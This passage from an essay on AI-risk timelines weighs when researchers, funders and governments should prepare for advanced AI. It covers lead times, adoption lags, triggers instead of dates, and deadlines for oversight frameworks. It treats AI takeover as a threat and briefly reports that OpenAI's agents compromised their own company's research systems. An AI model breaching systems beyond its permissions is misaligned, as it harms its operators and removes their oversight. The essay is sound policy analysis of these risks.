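In 2014, when surveys put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, Ord gave nearly the opposite advice in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He argued that early research on a specific danger may address the wrong one, because people see distant threats poorly, or may take years to do what later tools would make easy. He thought such research could be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later. He recommended using early effort to choose a direction, gain skills and influence, and recruit people, which could be worth ten times as much early on as later. He made a partial exception for research that must go through many stages in order, because adding people at the end can't make up for a late start.

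Most of that advice depends on having time for growth. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of the effective altruism movement, which has funded much AI safety work, at 10–25% a year. Over 25 years, growth at those rates multiplies resources between 11-fold and 265-fold, but over three years it less than doubles them. If advanced AI is only a few years away, recruiting has little time to produce results, and the danger is also close enough for researchers to target specific work well.

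Funders face a similar problem. Forethought compares scenarios in which AI automates all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well, because new organisations have to hire and new researchers have to learn. Forethought concludes that experienced people who can start immediately should probably focus on the 2027 scenario if they want to prevent an AI takeover, while funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035.

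The same note also argues that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world then goes on to do well, and that a sudden arrival in 2027 would make it easier for a handful of people to seize power. In its two sets of estimates, a future without an AI takeover is 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Leaving aside which scenario is likelier, someone would therefore have to expect to reduce takeover risk by 30–50% more in the 2027 scenario to prefer focusing on it. Forethought warns that estimates made on a different day could have favored the 2027 scenario. Its advice to funders is more reliable because it depends mostly on how long it takes for funding to produce trained people.

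Planning for an early date can also damage planners' credibility. A deadline with a 10% chance of being right will pass without incident nine times out of ten. If planners announce three such deadlines in a row, there is a 73% chance that all three pass without incident, even though every probability was correct. Cotton-Barratt thought that fear of looking silly probably keeps people away from work on early arrival, but that if this work grows large and sounds confident, a missed date could make it harder to get attention for the more likely late scenario.

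Ord expects some of this damage in 2027. The AI 2027 scenario illustrated how things might go, but many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction. He thinks academics hope people will take a named year as a median, but that most take it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". Publishing a probability with the date should help, though probably not much once the date is in a headline.

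Policies made in a hurry can do damage too. Ord's example is US export controls on advanced chips. They may give the United States an advantage for some years, but by 2035 China will have had 13 years of extra reason to build its own chip industry. Whether the controls were a mistake therefore depends partly on when advanced AI arrives. Turchin likewise expected that quick attempts to ban AI would fail and harm longer projects.

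One response is to look for measures that work whenever advanced AI arrives. *Enough about AI timelines* recommends this and gives a pause in AI development as an example, because the case for a pause doesn't depend on exactly how capable AI has become. Planners then don't have to rewrite the plan whenever a company releases a new model. But such measures can still take time to put in place, and a pause that takes six years to negotiate is no use if advanced AI arrives in three.

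Ord prefers that different people prepare for different arrival dates. He thinks governments should check that somebody is preparing for each plausible period, but no individual has to cover them all. In his view, governments do far too little to prepare for early arrival, and specialists in AI risk may do too little to prepare for late arrival.

On this view, premise 6 is right about part of the work. Someone has to be ready for the earliest plausible date, and preparing for it probably deserves more than its share of effort because so few people are ready. But applying the premise to everyone would be a mistake, because it would end projects that have a good chance of finishing in time and that couldn't be completed if they were started later.

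### Whether slow adoption buys time

All of this assumes that protection has to be ready when advanced AI arrives. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that large effects will come much later. They treat inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products as separate stages, and find limits on how fast each can go. They expect economic and social transformation to take decades, even if invention becomes arbitrarily fast.

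Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric power did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained much only after they had redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

They find similar delays with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Of about 50 applications in which organisations predict people's behaviour, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend, most still use decades-old statistical methods. One reason is safety, since complicated models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. A widely used tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

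If the harm comes with adoption, planners can add the adoption lag to the arrival date. With a lag of 20 years, project B would be ready in time even if advanced AI arrived tomorrow.

Kapoor and Narayanan, now writing with Rishi Bommasani, kept the core of this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), after two years of very fast progress. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They want institutional reform and consider societal resilience the most neglected defence.

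The argument works well for harms that require many people to use AI, such as mass unemployment, but it is much weaker for harms that don't. When OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own research systems in the summer of 2026, no customer had to adopt anything first. An AI company can also use a new model in its own research without waiting for other industries to reorganise. The deadline for those dangers is still when the capability arrives, or possibly earlier, because a model can do serious damage before it can do most intellectual work.

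Slow institutions also delay protection. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, imagines the past century's history running ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Technology can speed up this way, but people still need time to read, argue and sleep, and elections and treaty talks keep to their schedules. Institutions that need years to act would therefore have to start before the rapid change begins.

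They agree that some preparation can wait. If AI will soon be much better than people at finding new drugs, extra manual searching today gains little. Other work can't wait, either because the danger comes before AI can help with it or because the opportunity disappears. For example, the United States and China might agree today that whichever builds superintelligence first will share power with the other. A guaranteed 20% of the benefits could be worth more to each than a 20% chance of everything. They would have to sign before either side wins, because the winner would no longer have a reason to.

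This is a good reply to anyone who treats slow adoption as a reason to delay, but Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want reform now. The two camps disagree about how fast the world will change, but they would start much of the same work at the same time. They disagree more about drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor think that interventions designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

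### Triggers instead of dates

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that decision-makers agree in advance on a trigger for treating rapid change as under way, such as AI having automated half of the labour of machine learning researchers. With a trigger, planners don't have to name a year or defend a forecast that turned out wrong.

It still has to leave time to act. Suppose that the danger begins when some measured quantity reaches a level $H$, that the quantity doubles every $T_2$ months and that safeguards take $L$ months to put in place. The trigger must then be no higher than

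$$h = H \times 2^{-L/T_2}$$

If safeguards take a year and the quantity doubles every seven months, work on them must start by the time the quantity reaches 30% of the dangerous level. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon now does, work must start by 10%. At that speed, a company that waits until the quantity reaches half the dangerous level has less than four months left.

The threshold for AI-accelerated progress in Anthropic's safety policy applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold on the basis of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

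Acting on expected progress is sensible when growth is this fast, because a company that waits for proof may have no time left to respond. But the trigger then depends on the company's own forecast, and under commercial pressure it could persuade itself that the speed-up is further off. Outsiders can't easily check the forecast, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment.

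Governments more often work to dates. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. That gives them until November 2027, which is also Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder. A framework finished on time would keep about half its value even on his forecast, and more on the others.

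However, a framework protects nobody until countries have put it into force and inspectors have started work. If that took three more years, the total lead time would be four years, and the framework would be ready in late 2030. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, the chance that an Automated Coder arrives after that is below 10%, while under the Forecasting Research Institute's medians, its own milestone would more likely than not still be ahead. If the early forecasts are right, shortening those three years, for instance by setting up the inspectorate during the talks, would add more protection than finishing the text a few months sooner.
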